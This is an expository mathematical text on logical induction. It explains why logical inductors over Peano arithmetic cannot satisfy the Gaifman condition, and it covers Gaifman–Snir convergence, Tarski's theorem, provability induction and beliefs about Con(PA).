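Gaifman and Snir then prove that a reasoner who keeps gathering evidence will almost certainly arrive at the truth. Suppose the reasoner learns, one at a time, whether each of the sentences e_1, e_2, e_3, … is true, and that any two different worlds differ on at least one of them. If worlds differ only in the colours of ravens, for example, observing every raven in turn is enough. Then, with probability 1, the probability of every true sentence given the first n results tends to 1 as n grows, and the probability of every false sentence tends to 0. This holds even for sentences that no finite amount of evidence can prove or refute, such as "infinitely many ravens are white".

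The proof uses the fact that the current probability of φ is always the average of its possible values after the next observation, weighted by how likely each result is. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Joseph Doob proved that such probabilities converge, with probability 1, to the probability of φ given all the evidence. All the evidence determines a single world, in which φ is either true or false, so the limit is 1 or 0. This step would fail if the worlds could contain unnumbered ravens, because two worlds could then agree on every observation and disagree about φ.

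A second part of the theorem concerns two reasoners with different priors. If they give probability 0 to the same sets of worlds and see the same evidence, then with probability 1 their largest disagreement about any sentence in the language tends to 0. The theorem also allows the reasoner to choose each test based on earlier results, as long as the tests eventually distinguish between the worlds.

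Gaifman and Snir call these results an "inner justification", because "with probability 1" refers to the reasoner's own prior. A prior that treats every raven as a coin toss satisfies the theorem, but if all ravens are black, it never learns this. It gives that world probability 0, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence there. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long convergence takes.

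In a world of probability 0, the probability of a true hypothesis may fail to approach 1 even if its prior is high. Suppose a sequence of bits comes from one of two equally probable sources. The first makes every even-numbered bit 0 and chooses the others at random, while the second makes every odd-numbered bit 0 and chooses the others at random. Suppose also that every bit turns out to be 0, so the hypothesis that all even-numbered bits are 0 is true. Its probability is 1/3 after each odd-numbered bit and returns to 1/2 after each even-numbered bit, so it never converges. A reasoner who saw only the even-numbered bits would become certain of the hypothesis, as the ratio formula predicts. That formula covers conditioning on the instances alone, but here the reasoner also sees the odd-numbered bits, and each 0 among them is evidence for the second source.

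Gaifman and Snir's theorem is about learning from observation. Since every world has the same arithmetic, every arithmetical truth has probability 1 before any evidence arrives, and a reasoner of this kind has no uncertainty about Con(PA).

### A prior that learns general claims

To learn a universal claim from its instances, a prior must satisfy the Gaifman condition and give the claim a positive probability. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* asks which claims can receive a positive probability without violating the condition. It considers two forms of non-dogmatism, both named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century mathematician who held that an event of probability 0, singled out in advance, will not happen:

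- The strong Cournot principle requires a positive probability for every sentence that is true in some structure.
- The plain Cournot principle requires a positive probability only for sentences that are true in some separating structure. Roughly, a structure is separating if every true existence claim in it has an example that the language can name.

The paper proves that a prior can learn every universal claim true in some separating structure if and only if the prior satisfies the Gaifman condition and the plain Cournot principle.

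It also constructs such a prior by listing all the sentences that are true in some separating structure as χ_1, χ_2, χ_3, …, and choosing for each χ_i a separating structure in which it is true. Structure i gets a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), so the first three weights are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. Since 1/(i(i+1)) = 1/i − 1/(i+1), the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true.

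The plain Cournot principle holds because χ_i has a probability of at least 1/(i(i+1)). The tenth sentence on the list, for example, has a probability of at least 1/110. To check the Gaifman condition, consider a universal claim and the first 99 structures, which have a total weight of 0.99. If the claim is false in one of them, some named object is a counterexample, so that structure stops contributing to the probability that the first n instances are all true once n is large enough to include the object. When n is large enough for every such structure, this probability exceeds the claim's probability by at most 0.01. Using more structures makes this bound as small as we like, so the gap tends to 0 as n grows.

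This proves that a suitable prior exists but does not provide a way to compute one. The construction requires deciding which sentences are true in some separating structure, which no program can do.

The strong principle cannot always replace the plain one. Suppose a language has only one name, a, and one property, p. The sentence "a has p, but something does not" is true in some structures, all of which contain an unnamed object. The strong Cournot principle therefore requires the sentence to have a positive probability. But a is the only named object, so the Gaifman condition requires "everything has p" and "a has p" to have the same probability. The probability of "a has p, but something does not" must then be 0.

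In arithmetic, "PA is inconsistent" plays the same role. It is true only in some models of PA with non-standard numbers, which the numerals 0, 1, 2, … do not name. The plain principle allows a prior to give it probability 0, and the Gaifman condition requires this. Logical inductors are non-dogmatic in the strong sense, so in the limit they give it positive probability.

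## Why can no logical inductor satisfy the Gaifman condition?

The quickest proof uses Con(PA). The Gaifman condition requires the limit P_∞ of a logical inductor over PA to give this sentence probability 1, but non-dogmatism requires its probability to be below 1. Giving up non-dogmatism would not help, because P_∞ is limit-computable and no limit-computable, coherent assignment over PA satisfies the condition, even when it is restricted to Π1 sentences. A reasoner that also gives up most of coherence can believe every true Π1 sentence, but then it gives some true Π2 sentence probability 0.

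### The conflict with non-dogmatism

Let ψ(n) be "no proof of a contradiction from PA has n or fewer symbols". PA proves every ψ(n), and the Alignment Forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* uses these sentences as an example of an infinite sequence of theorems. Every finite conjunction of them has probability 1, so the Gaifman condition requires "for all n, ψ(n)" to have probability 1 too. But this sentence is Con(PA), and non-dogmatism keeps its probability below 1.

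The argument requires only that theorems have probability 1 and that Con(PA) has a probability below 1. It doesn't matter whether the probabilities are additive or whether a program can approximate them.

Adding Con(PA) to the axioms does not make the Gaifman condition hold. A logical inductor over the stronger theory gives Con(PA) probability 1, but that theory cannot prove its own consistency, so the same argument applies to its consistency statement. If we instead add the negation of Con(PA), the resulting theory is still consistent, and we can show that the condition fails without using non-dogmatism. Coherence gives Con(PA) probability 0, while every ψ(n) is still a theorem and has probability 1.

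One way to try to avoid this conflict is to weaken non-dogmatism. The trader that keeps the price of "PA is inconsistent" above 0 profits only in worlds where a non-standard number encodes a proof of a contradiction. If the definition of exploitation excluded those worlds, the price could fall to 0 and Con(PA) could reach 1. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* makes a similar choice when it pairs the Gaifman condition with the plain Cournot principle, which does not require "PA is inconsistent" to have positive probability. The question is then whether a computable market could satisfy the Gaifman condition if it did not have to be non-dogmatic.

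### The full condition and arithmetical truth

Mercier and colleagues prove that only one coherent assignment over PA satisfies the Gaifman condition for every universal claim. That assignment gives probability 1 to sentences that are true of the natural numbers and 0 to sentences that are false.

The proof starts with sentences that have one quantifier ("for all" or "there is") and adds quantifiers one at a time. Consider a sentence "there is an x such that ψ(x)", where a computation can check whether ψ holds for any given number. If the sentence is true, some number satisfies ψ, say 17. PA can verify ψ(17) and so proves the sentence, which therefore has probability 1. If the sentence is false, PA refutes ψ(n) for every n. Then "ψ(0) or … or ψ(n)" has probability 0 for every n, and by the Gaifman condition so does the sentence. The false case needs the Gaifman condition, although Mercier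 and colleagues attribute the whole step to PA's ability to verify computations. PA does not refute every false sentence of this form. For example, it does not refute "PA is inconsistent".

Π1 sentences are the negations of these existence claims, so their probabilities are also correct.

The twin prime conjecture has two quantifiers, since it says that for every x, some pair of twin primes lies above x. Each instance, such as the claim that some pair lies above 1,000, is an existence claim with one quantifier. If the conjecture is true, every instance has probability 1. Any finite conjunction of instances then has probability 1 as well, so the Gaifman condition gives the conjecture probability 1. If the conjecture is false, some instance is false and has probability 0. The conjecture implies that instance, so the conjecture also has probability 0.

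The same argument works for each additional quantifier. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, so the argument covers every arithmetical sentence.

The theorem contains a misprint. It requires P(φ or ψ) to equal P(φ) × P(ψ) when φ and ψ exclude each other, but the product should be a sum. With the product, every sentence would have probability 1, because P(φ) × P(not φ) would have to equal P(φ or not φ), which is 1. The proof uses the rule that P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ), which follows from the sum.

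We can now apply Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula in the language of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Suppose a formula True(x) held of exactly those numbers that encode true sentences. Gödel's methods would then produce a sentence τ that PA proves equivalent to "True does not hold of the number that encodes τ". So τ would be true exactly when True does not hold of its number, which contradicts our assumption about True. Therefore no such formula exists.

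A logical inductor whose limit satisfied the full Gaifman condition would provide one. Its prices are computable, so the language of arithmetic can express "the price of φ on day n is above 1/2". The limiting price would be 1 for every true sentence and 0 for every false one, so φ would be true exactly when

there is a day after which the price of φ is always above 1/2.

This is a formula of arithmetic, so by Tarski's theorem it cannot define truth. The limit of a logical inductor therefore cannot satisfy the full Gaifman condition, whether or not it is non-dogmatic.

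The same reasoning rules out any assignment definable in arithmetic, including those that no computable market could produce. If a formula defined an assignment that satisfied the condition, another formula could pick out the sentences with probability 1, which would be the true ones. Mercier and colleagues extend the result to languages with extra symbols for empirical facts. A formula can pick out the sentences that lack those symbols, so a definition of the whole assignment would still yield a definition of arithmetical truth.

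Demski had sketched the argument about quantifiers years earlier, in a mailing-list discussion that Laurent (2013) opened about Marcus Hutter's paper *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*. Demski described a reasoner that conditions on all the basic facts of arithmetic, such as particular sums and products. It learns the true existence claims by finding examples that prove them, and the true Π1 sentences through the Gaifman condition. It can then treat all of these as known and learn the true sentences with two quantifiers, and so on. Demski concluded that the condition seemed useless for modelling uncertainty about mathematics.

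In the discussion that Laurent started, Hutter accepted that no formula of arithmetic defines such a prior. He had intended it as a model of induction and an ideal to approximate, like Solomonoff's prior. But Solomonoff's prior is limit-computable, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that requiring a computable approximation rules out Hutter's proposal.

Gaifman and Snir knew of the obstacle, since their framework gives every arithmetical truth probability 1 by definition. They responded by changing what it means to define a probability assignment. They count an assignment as definable if a formula defines its values only on sentences that combine basic empirical claims, such as "raven 7 is black", using "and", "or" and "not". The Gaifman condition determines all the other probabilities from these values. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the numerals,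 so the definition covers none of the richer hypotheses that were the reason for including arithmetic in the language.

Tarski's theorem leaves open whether a logical inductor could satisfy the Gaifman condition if the condition were limited to the simplest universal claims. The theorem shows that truth for all sentences of arithmetic cannot be defined within arithmetic, but truth for sentences with any fixed number of quantifiers can be.

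### The condition for Π1 sentences alone

The Gaifman condition requires a coherent assignment over PA to give probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. This would be easy if only Π1 sentences needed probabilities. A program could price each one at 1 dollar until it found a counterexample, and at 0 afterwards. Its prices would converge to 1 for the true Π1 sentences and to 0 for the false ones. The difficulty is that coherence links these probabilities to those of all other sentences.

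Garrabrant and colleagues state that computable approximability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity cannot all hold together. The proof given here is a reconstruction that applies the leftmost-path construction of Mercier and colleagues to a theory stronger than PA.

Let T be the theory whose axioms are those of PA together with every true Π1 sentence. T is consistent because its axioms are all true of the natural numbers, although no program can list them. Suppose P is a limit-computable assignment that is coherent over PA and gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. Any proof in T uses only finitely many Π1 sentences. Each of them has probability 1, so their conjunction does too, and so does anything PA can derive from it. Therefore P is coherent over T.

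The next step uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever halts. As Mercier and colleagues recall, a function is limit-computable exactly when a program with a halting oracle can compute it. Suppose we have a computable sequence of guesses that converges to P(φ), and we want to know P(φ) to within 0.01. The program tries m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each m, it considers a search that halts if it finds two guesses, both from day m or later, that differ by more than 0.01, and it uses the oracle to check whether that search ever halts. If the search never halts, the guess on day m is within 0.01 of P(φ). Such an m must exist because the guesses converge.

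A program with the oracle can therefore carry out the leftmost-path construction on P. Since P is coherent over T, the result is a completion of T.

But no program with a halting oracle can do this. The reason is that T can verify everything such a program does. A full record of a run contains three sorts of entries:

- ordinary steps of computation, which PA can check;
- answers from the oracle that some program halts, which PA can confirm by running that program;
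- answers from the oracle that some program never halts, each of which is a true Π1 sentence and so an axiom of T.

The argument that no ordinary program can compute a completion of PA therefore also applies to T. There is again a sentence equivalent to "the program answers 'no' to this sentence". T can verify the program's answer, so it proves the sentence if the answer is "no" and refutes it if the answer is "yes". The program's answer is wrong in both cases, so P cannot exist.

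The proof doesn't depend on traders, so it applies to every computable procedure with a coherent limit. Demski's random theories, for example, must give some true Π1 sentence a probability below 1. The limit-computable version of the Lindenbaum construction gives every sentence a probability of 0 or 1, so it must give some true Π1 sentence probability 0. Listing the sentences in a different computable order may change which true Π1 sentence gets probability 0, but there will always be at least one.

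Non-dogmatism also implies that a logical inductor over PA assigns a limiting probability below 1 to every true Π1 sentence that PA does not prove, so the Gaifman condition fails as widely as it could.

### What happens with less coherence

Relaxing coherence, which causes the trouble with Π1 sentences, can lead to trouble with Π2 sentences. Will Sawin and Demski proved a theorem about this at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their technical report, *Computable probability distributions which converge on believing true Π1 sentences will disbelieve true Π2 sentences*, in 2014. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, if a reasoner's probabilities for true Π1 sentences converge to 1, and the probabilities have "some plausible coherence properties", then some short true Π2 sentences have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

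With full coherence, no such reasoner exists, as the argument about the halting oracle shows. The theorem is therefore of interest for reasoners who are less than fully coherent. The abstract does not list the coherence properties, but a single weak one is enough to prove a result of this kind:

- If PA proves that φ and χ are not both true, and φ has a limiting probability of 1, then χ has a limiting probability of 0.

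Some computable reasoners do have this property and also come to believe every true Π1 sentence. One of them gives each Π1 sentence probability 1 until it finds a counterexample, and every other sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof. In the limit it believes only theorems and true Π1 sentences. All of these are true, so anything that contradicts one of them is false and has probability 0. But this reasoner gives the twin prime conjecture probability 0 unless PA proves it. A less crude method might treat the twin prime conjecture better, but it would have to give probability 0 to some other true Π2 sentence.

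The following proof, also a reconstruction, finds such a sentence for any computable sequence of prices that has the weak property, converges, and tends to 1 on every true Π1 sentence. Gödel's methods produce a sentence λ that PA proves equivalent to

for every k and every m, there is a day after day m on which the price of λ is below 1/k.

In other words, λ is true exactly when its own price keeps returning to values as close to 0 as we like. A single number can encode both k and m, and a program can compute the price on any given day, so λ is a Π2 sentence.

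Suppose λ is false. Then its price eventually stays at or above some positive level, say 1/20 after day 1,000. The sentence "After day 1,000, the price of λ is never below 1/20" is then a true Π1 sentence, so its limiting probability is 1. This sentence contradicts λ, so by the weak coherence property the price of λ tends to 0, which is impossible if it never falls below 1/20 after day 1,000. The same contradiction arises for any other day and level, so λ must be true. Its price therefore keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0, and since the price converges, its limit is 0.

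The reasoner gives probability 0 to λ even though λ is true and fairly simple, being little longer than a description of the program that computes the prices.

Requiring slightly less than certainty about true Π1 sentences does not help much. Suppose that every true Π1 sentence has a limiting probability of at least 99%, and that the limiting probabilities of two sentences add up to at most 1 whenever PA proves that they exclude each other. Let λ′ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of λ′ is below 2 cents on infinitely many days". If λ′ were false, its price would be at least 2 cents from some day on. The sentence stating this for that particular day would be a true Π1 sentence, so it would have a limiting probability of at least 99%, leaving at most 1% for λ′. This is a contradiction, because the limiting price of λ′ would also have to be at least 2 cents. So λ′ is true, and its limiting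 probability is at most 2%. If the 99% becomes 99.9999%, the same argument with a lower threshold gives a true Π2 sentence a limiting probability of at most 0.0002%.

By contrast, a logical inductor over PA has a positive limiting price for λ. If the limit were 0, λ would be a true Π2 sentence, so PA would not refute it, and non-dogmatism would require the limit to be positive. Since the limit is positive, λ is false. Suppose the limit is 0.2. Then there is a day N from which the inductor's price for λ is never below 0.1, and the statement that this holds is Π1 and true. This statement is inconsistent with λ, so by coherence its limiting probability is at most 0.8.

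### Which requirements can hold together?

Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski for the result that four properties are incompatible: computable approximability, non-dogmatism, Gaifman inductivity and a very weak form of coherence. How much this result adds depends on the definition of non-dogmatism. Under the definition that logical inductors satisfy, every unprovable sentence must have probability below 1. This contradicts Gaifman inductivity even without assuming computability or coherence. Gaifman inductivity requires the unprovable sentence Con(PA) to have probability 1, because a reasoner who has checked every proof should be certain that none leads to a contradiction.

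The result is more informative if we require only that no true sentence have probability 0. This weaker requirement allows certainty about Con(PA), and arithmetical truth itself satisfies it. But using the sentence λ, we can show that no computably approximable reasoner with the weak coherence property satisfies both this requirement and Gaifman inductivity.

Dropping that property removes the conflict. For example, a program can treat Π1 sentences as before and assign probability 50% to every other sentence until it finds a proof or a refutation. In the limit, every true Π1 sentence has probability 1 and no true sentence has probability 0. But the program can give 50% to a Π2 sentence that contradicts a Π1 sentence to which it gives probability 1.

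For reasoners about PA, the possible combinations include these:

| Requirements | Compatible? | Example or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Computable approximability, coherence, non-dogmatism | Yes | Any logical inductor |
| Non-dogmatism, Gaifman inductivity | No | Con(PA) |
| Computable approximability, coherence, Gaifman inductivity | No | A halting oracle could compute a completion of T |
| Coherence, Gaifman inductivity, no true sentence at 0 | Yes | Truth in the ordinary numbers |
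| Computable approximability, Gaifman inductivity, weak coherence | Yes | Price Π1 sentences at 1 until refuted, all others at 0 until proved |
| Computable approximability, Gaifman inductivity, no true sentence at 0 | Yes | Price Π1 sentences at 1 until refuted, all others at 1/2 until settled |
| Computable approximability, Gaifman inductivity, weak coherence, no true sentence at 0 | No | The sentence λ |

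Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of their listed requirements, computable approximability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders. Coherence in the limit and non-dogmatism follow from these two, so no logical inductor over PA can satisfy the Gaifman condition, however it is built.

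## What do logical inductors learn about general claims instead?

A logical inductor over PA never becomes certain of a true Π1 sentence that PA does not prove, but it does become confident in the sentence's instances. If "for all x, ψ(x)" is a true Π1 sentence and f is any computable function, however fast it grows, then the price on day n of "ψ(x) holds for every x up to f(n)" tends to 1. When the instances are observations instead of theorems, the probability under the limit P_∞ that the next object will fit the pattern approaches 1, but the probability of the universal claim does not.

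### Pricing theorems before their proofs arrive

The result about Π1 sentences follows from a theorem called provability induction. If an efficient program outputs a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. If it outputs refutable sentences instead, P_n(φ_n) tends to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many claims without proofs, and the market to G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After verifying enough of the claims, Hardy began to trust new ones long before he could prove them.

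To prove the theorem, suppose that the price of φ_n on day n is below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader can buy a share on one of these days, wait for the proof and then buy another. Checking whether a proof has arrived may take longer than the trader's daily time limit allows, so on day n it runs each check for at most n steps. It still detects each proof eventually, though possibly late.

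The trader never holds more than one share in total of sentences that it still counts as unsettled. On day n, it uses the rest of this allowance to buy φ_n if the price is 90 cents or less, and buys nothing if the price is 95 cents or more. Between those prices, the fraction it uses falls steadily as the price rises, which makes the strategy continuous.

Suppose the trader has bought S shares so far. It has paid at most 0.95 × S dollars, and all but one share's worth of its purchases have proofs, so they are worth a dollar a share in every surviving world. Its net worth is therefore at least

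(S − 1) − 0.95 × S = 0.05 × S − 1 dollars.

The trader is never down more than 1 dollar, and after buying 1,000 shares it is at least 49 dollars ahead. The total number of shares it buys, S, grows without bound. If its purchases dwindled toward zero, proofs of the sentences it had already bought would free up nearly its whole allowance, and it would buy nearly a whole share at the next price below 90 cents.

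The length of the proofs affects only how often the trader can trade. If φ_n takes 10^n days to prove, the trader may buy only a few shares in the first million days, but it still eventually makes unlimited profits. This is why the theorem gives no useful bound on how soon the prices become accurate.

The market can learn more than one theorem a day. A program that writes out only φ_1, φ_4, φ_9 and so on is also efficient, so the price of φ_(n²) on day n tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the same holds for other polynomial speeds, such as 10n³ + 3.

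### Trust in consistency

For any computable function f, PA proves every sentence of the form "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols", because it can verify a check of every string up to that length. An efficient program can write these sentences out even if f is the Ackermann function, because each sentence contains a description of f and the number n, not the value f(n). By provability induction, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1.

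Garrabrant and colleagues imagine showing a logical inductor a program that tries a new method of finding a contradiction in PA on each input. The inductor learns to give the nth attempt, by day n, a low probability of success, however long that attempt would take to run. They call this result Belief in Finitistic Consistency.

The result extends to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even one stronger than PA. For example, if ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor over PA learns to expect that no ZFC proof of at most f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, but it can prove the result of checking every ZFC proof up to a given length.

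Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these results are unimpressive on their own. A procedure that treats every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction would also achieve them, but it might accept an inconsistent theory for a very long time. Logical inductors learn sooner to assign such theories a low probability of being consistent. If an efficient program writes out a sequence of inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by day n. This again follows from provability induction, because PA can verify a contradiction and so proves each of these sentences.

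None of this makes the price of Con(PA) tend to 1. Suppose its limit is 0.60:

| Sentence | Its price on day n tends to |
|---|---|
| No contradiction from PA has n or fewer symbols | 1 |
| No contradiction from PA has 2^n or fewer symbols | 1 |
| No contradiction from PA has Ack(n, n) or fewer symbols | 1 |
| PA is inconsistent, but every contradiction has more than Ack(n, n) symbols | 0.40 |
| PA is consistent | 0.60 |

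The fourth price follows from the others. For every n, PA proves that no contradiction has Ack(n, n) or fewer symbols, so it proves that the fourth sentence is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". The fourth sentence then has a limiting probability of 0.40 for every n, and by Affine Coherence its price on day n tends to 0.40. The market continues to assign a probability of about 40% to a contradiction, but the probability it assigns to one within any computable bound approaches 0.

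The theorem applies to each function f separately, so it does not give a single day by which the price has settled above 99 cents for every f. The price may take much longer to settle when f(n) is Ack(n, n) than when it is 2^n.

### Programs that never halt

A program that searches for a contradiction in PA halts exactly when PA is inconsistent, so questions about consistency are also questions about halting. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about sequences of programs, each with an input, that an efficient program can write out:

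- If all the programs halt, the price on day n of "the nth program halts" tends to 1, however long the programs run.
- If PA proves of each program that it never halts, this price tends to 0.
- If none of the programs halts, whether or not PA can prove it, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 for every computable f.

The last theorem holds because PA can prove that the nth program does not halt within f(n) steps by working through those steps. Consider a program that ignores its input and searches for a contradiction in PA. PA cannot prove that it runs forever, so by non-dogmatism "the program halts" has a positive limiting probability. Yet the price of "the program halts within Ack(n, n) steps" tends to 0 as n grows.

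Garrabrant and colleagues say such programs belong in a "don't hold your breath" category, along with some programs that do halt after a very long time. The inductor learns when to stop expecting a program to halt within any reasonable time, which doesn't contradict Turing's theorem that no program can decide every case of halting.

### The next object and all objects

In these examples every instance is a theorem, so P_∞ already gives each one probability 1. To see how P_∞ learns from observations, we can add a predicate R to the language of PA and read R(x) as "object x is red". The axioms do not determine which objects are red. Let E_n be "the first n objects are red", and let U be "all objects are red".

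As in the raven example, the sentences R(0), R(1), R(2), … are jointly consistent with "not all objects are red", since the exception can have a non-standard number. Uniform Non-Dogmatism therefore keeps the probabilities of the sentences "E_n, but not U" above a single positive number, so the completions in which every object with a standard number is red, but some other object is not, have a positive total probability. U also has a positive probability, because the axioms do not refute it.

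For illustration, suppose that P_∞ gives 8% to U and 2% to the possibility that the only exceptions are non-standard. The other 90% goes to exceptions with ordinary numbers, and the probability that the first exception is object k is 0.90/((k+1)(k+2)). This is 45% for object 0, 15% for object 1 and 7.5% for object 2. The probabilities for the objects from n onwards add up to 0.90/(n+1), so

P_∞(E_n) = 0.10 + 0.90/(n+1).

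| Red objects seen | Next object is red | All objects are red | Only exceptions are non-standard | Some ordinary exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 90% |
| 10 | 96.3% | 44.0% | 11.0% | 45% |
| 100 | 99.92% | 73.5% | 18.4% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.9991% | 79.3% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.999999% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.0009% |

As n grows, P_∞(E_n) tends to 0.10. The probability that the next object is red given E_n, P_∞(E_(n+1)) / P_∞(E_n), therefore tends to 1, and the probability of U given E_n, 0.08 / P_∞(E_n), tends to 80%. Observing more red objects makes an ordinary exception less likely, but it doesn't change the four-to-one odds between U and a non-standard exception, because every numbered object is red in both cases.

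The probabilities of a real logical inductor would be less smooth. A large power of ten has a much shorter description than most numbers of its size, so the Occam bounds guarantee that the first exception is more likely to fall on it than on most nearby numbers. The probability that the next object is red could dip slightly just before such a number. It still tends to 1, because P_∞(E_n) never rises and converges to a positive value.

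In one sense, P_∞ also learns the whole pattern. After 1,000 red objects, the completions in which every numbered object is red have a conditional probability of 0.10 / P_∞(E_1000), or 99.1%. So for every ordinary number N, "the first N objects are red" has a probability of at least 99.1%. This lower bound tends to 100% as the evidence grows.

But no sentence of the language means exactly that every object with an ordinary number is red. If some sentence S did, then R(0), R(1), R(2), … would together imply S. A proof of S from these sentences would use only finitely many of them, so E_n would imply S for some n. This is impossible, because S implies that object n is red and E_n does not. The closest available sentence is U, which also excludes non-standard exceptions.

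We get the same contrast if the deductive process reveals the observations R(0), R(1), R(2), … one by one as axioms. By provability induction, the price of R(f(n)) on day n tends to 1 for every computable f. U is still independent of the enlarged theory, so its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1.

### Is the missing certainty a defect?

Many people would say that it is. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* lists the confirmation of universal hypotheses among its goals for combining logic with probability. Scientists state laws in universal form and grow more confident in them as the laws pass tests. Someone who asks whether all the numbered objects are red does not mean to include objects with non-standard numbers.

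The complaint can also be stated in terms of trading. A trader who sells a share of "PA is inconsistent" every day at 40 cents collects 400 dollars in 1,000 days and will never have to pay out, because no contradiction will turn up. This does not count as exploitation, because the trader's losses grow without limit in surviving worlds with a non-standard proof of a contradiction. Someone interested only in the ordinary numbers could object that these worlds should not count.

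Garrabrant and colleagues defend the inductor's uncertainty by arguing that the deductive process never reveals evidence against non-standard numbers. Their description of the input supports this, since the algorithm receives only a series of statements about numbered basic sentences of arithmetic, such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". A theorem prover for PA would produce the same series whether its users had in mind the ordinary numbers or a non-standard model.

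"Logical Induction" also argues that the uncertainty is useful, because it lets us condition a logical inductor on any sentence consistent with its theory and get a logical inductor over the enlarged theory. For example, a logician may want to study PA together with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", and can condition on this axiom only if the inductor assigns it positive probability.

This argument supports giving "PA is inconsistent" a positive probability, but not a large one. A logician could condition on it just as well if its probability were 0.1% instead of 40%. Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim that the limiting probability of Con(PA) is particularly high, and non-dogmatism does not determine its value.

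A simpler learner would assume that a universal claim is true and reject it on finding a counterexample. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) cites Osherson and Weinstein's observation that such a learner can reach the right verdict with at most one change of mind. The paper adds that this requires the terms in the claim to keep the same meaning as the learner examines larger and larger collections.

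Even with fixed meanings, this learner is as confident in the claim before the first observation as after the millionth. The method also applies only to universal claims.

The critics are right that Con(PA) is true of the numbers most people have in mind, and that a limit of 60% does not reflect this. But it is hard to count this against logical inductors, because no computable procedure with a coherent limit can meet that standard. Mercier and colleagues consider it extremely natural to assume that every object has a name, but they drop the assumption because it rules out any prior definable in arithmetic.

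The missing certainty also has a limited practical effect. If a bet on the nth day concerns what a search will find within f(n) steps, the market learns to price it well. The missing certainty matters when a decision depends on whether the search will ever succeed. For example, a reasoner who gives "PA is inconsistent" a probability of 40% would pay up to 40 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if a contradiction is ever found, even though PA is consistent.

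### Adding Con(PA) as an axiom

Adding Con(PA) to the axioms makes it certain, but leaves the consistency statement of the enlarged theory uncertain. We can add that statement as an axiom too, and repeat the process. Let PA_0 be PA, and let PA_(k+1) be PA_k with the extra axiom Con(PA_k).

We can estimate how much uncertainty remains at each step by conditioning the original inductor on the new axioms. PA_k is consistent whenever PA_(k+1) is, so the probability of Con(PA_k) cannot rise as k grows. These statements are all true, so they are consistent with one another and with PA. By Uniform Non-Dogmatism, their probabilities stay above a fixed positive number. The probabilities therefore converge to a positive limit, and the probability of each statement given the previous one tends to 1.

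Suppose the probability of Con(PA_k) is 0.50 + 0.10/(k+1). Con(PA) then has a probability of 60%, as before. Given Con(PA), the probability of Con(PA_1) is 0.55/0.60, or 91.7%. Given Con(PA_1), the probability of Con(PA_2) is 97.0%, and given Con(PA_9), the probability of Con(PA_10) is 99.8%. Each new axiom leaves some uncertainty about the next, but that uncertainty shrinks as k grows.

The claim that every PA_k is consistent behaves like "all objects are red". It is equivalent to the consistency of PA_ω, the theory that contains the axioms of every PA_k, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them. PA_ω cannot prove its own consistency, so there is a positive probability that Con(PA_k) holds for every ordinary k but PA_ω is inconsistent. If this probability is 0.05 and Con(PA_ω) has a probability of 0.45, then the probability that Con(PA_k) holds for every ordinary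 k is 0.50. As we condition on more of the statements Con(PA_k), the probability of Con(PA_ω) rises towards 0.45/0.50, or 90%, and never exceeds it.

Adding Con(PA_ω) as an axiom gives a new theory that cannot prove its own consistency either. The same problem arises for every consistent theory that extends PA and whose axioms a program can list. Adding all the true Π1 sentences would make them all certain, but no program can list exactly those sentences, so no deductive process can reveal them all.

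## Why is learning by a logical inductor not Bayesian conditioning on a fixed prior?

A Bayesian begins with a prior, a fixed assignment of probabilities, and learns a fact E by conditioning on it, which replaces the probability of each sentence φ with P(φ and E) / P(E). A logical inductor over PA receives more theorems every day, but its prices are not a fixed prior conditioned on the theorems revealed so far. Conditioning a coherent prior over PA on a theorem changes nothing, and conditioning a weaker, computable prior on one theorem after another can make its probabilities swing up and down forever. One known prior avoids the swings, but its probabilities respond little to patterns among theorems.

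### Why conditioning on a theorem is idle

Suppose that θ is a theorem of PA and that P is coherent over PA. Then P(θ) = 1. PA proves that "φ and θ" is equivalent to φ, so P(φ and θ) = P(φ). The probability of φ given θ is therefore P(φ)/1 = P(φ). This holds for every sentence φ and every theorem θ, so conditioning P on the output of a deductive process that reveals only theorems of PA never changes it.

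Philosophers of science call a related difficulty the problem of old evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Mercury's orbit, which shifts in a way that Newtonian mechanics could not explain. Astronomers had long known about the shift when general relativity explained it, but they still counted it as strong evidence for the theory. They had learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the shift, and had no new observation to condition on. An ideal Bayesian would have known that fact all along. The philosophers Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey speculated in 1983 that solving the problem of logical omniscience would help with old evidence too.

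### How prices move instead

The algorithm in the 2016 paper never conditions on anything. Each day it searches for prices at which its composite trader has almost nothing to gain. Prices change daily because the traders' orders change.

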